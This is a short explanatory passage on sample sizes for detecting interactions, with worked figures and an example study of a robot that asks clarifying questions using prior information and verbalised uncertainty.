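Each group's average has a variance of σ²/n. A simple comparison involves two averages, so its variance is 2σ²/n. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so it involves four averages and its variance is 4σ²/n. Estimating it with the same precision takes twice as many people in each group, and there are twice as many groups, so the total is four times as large. Detecting a difference of 0.10 between two groups takes 2 × 98 = 196 people, and detecting an interaction of 0.10 takes 4 × 196 = 784.

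Interactions are often smaller than the effects of the displays themselves. In Amitai's first study, the combined display scored about 0.08 more than it would have if the displays' separate gains had just added together. Confirming an interaction of that size would take about 307 people per group, or more than 1,200 in total.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) has the four-group design needed to test whether two changes reinforce each other. The researchers varied whether a robot used prior information when choosing its questions, and whether it first named in words the feature it was unsure about. But their hypotheses concern the benefit of each change separately, which is the more realistic aim for a team that can recruit only a few hundred people.
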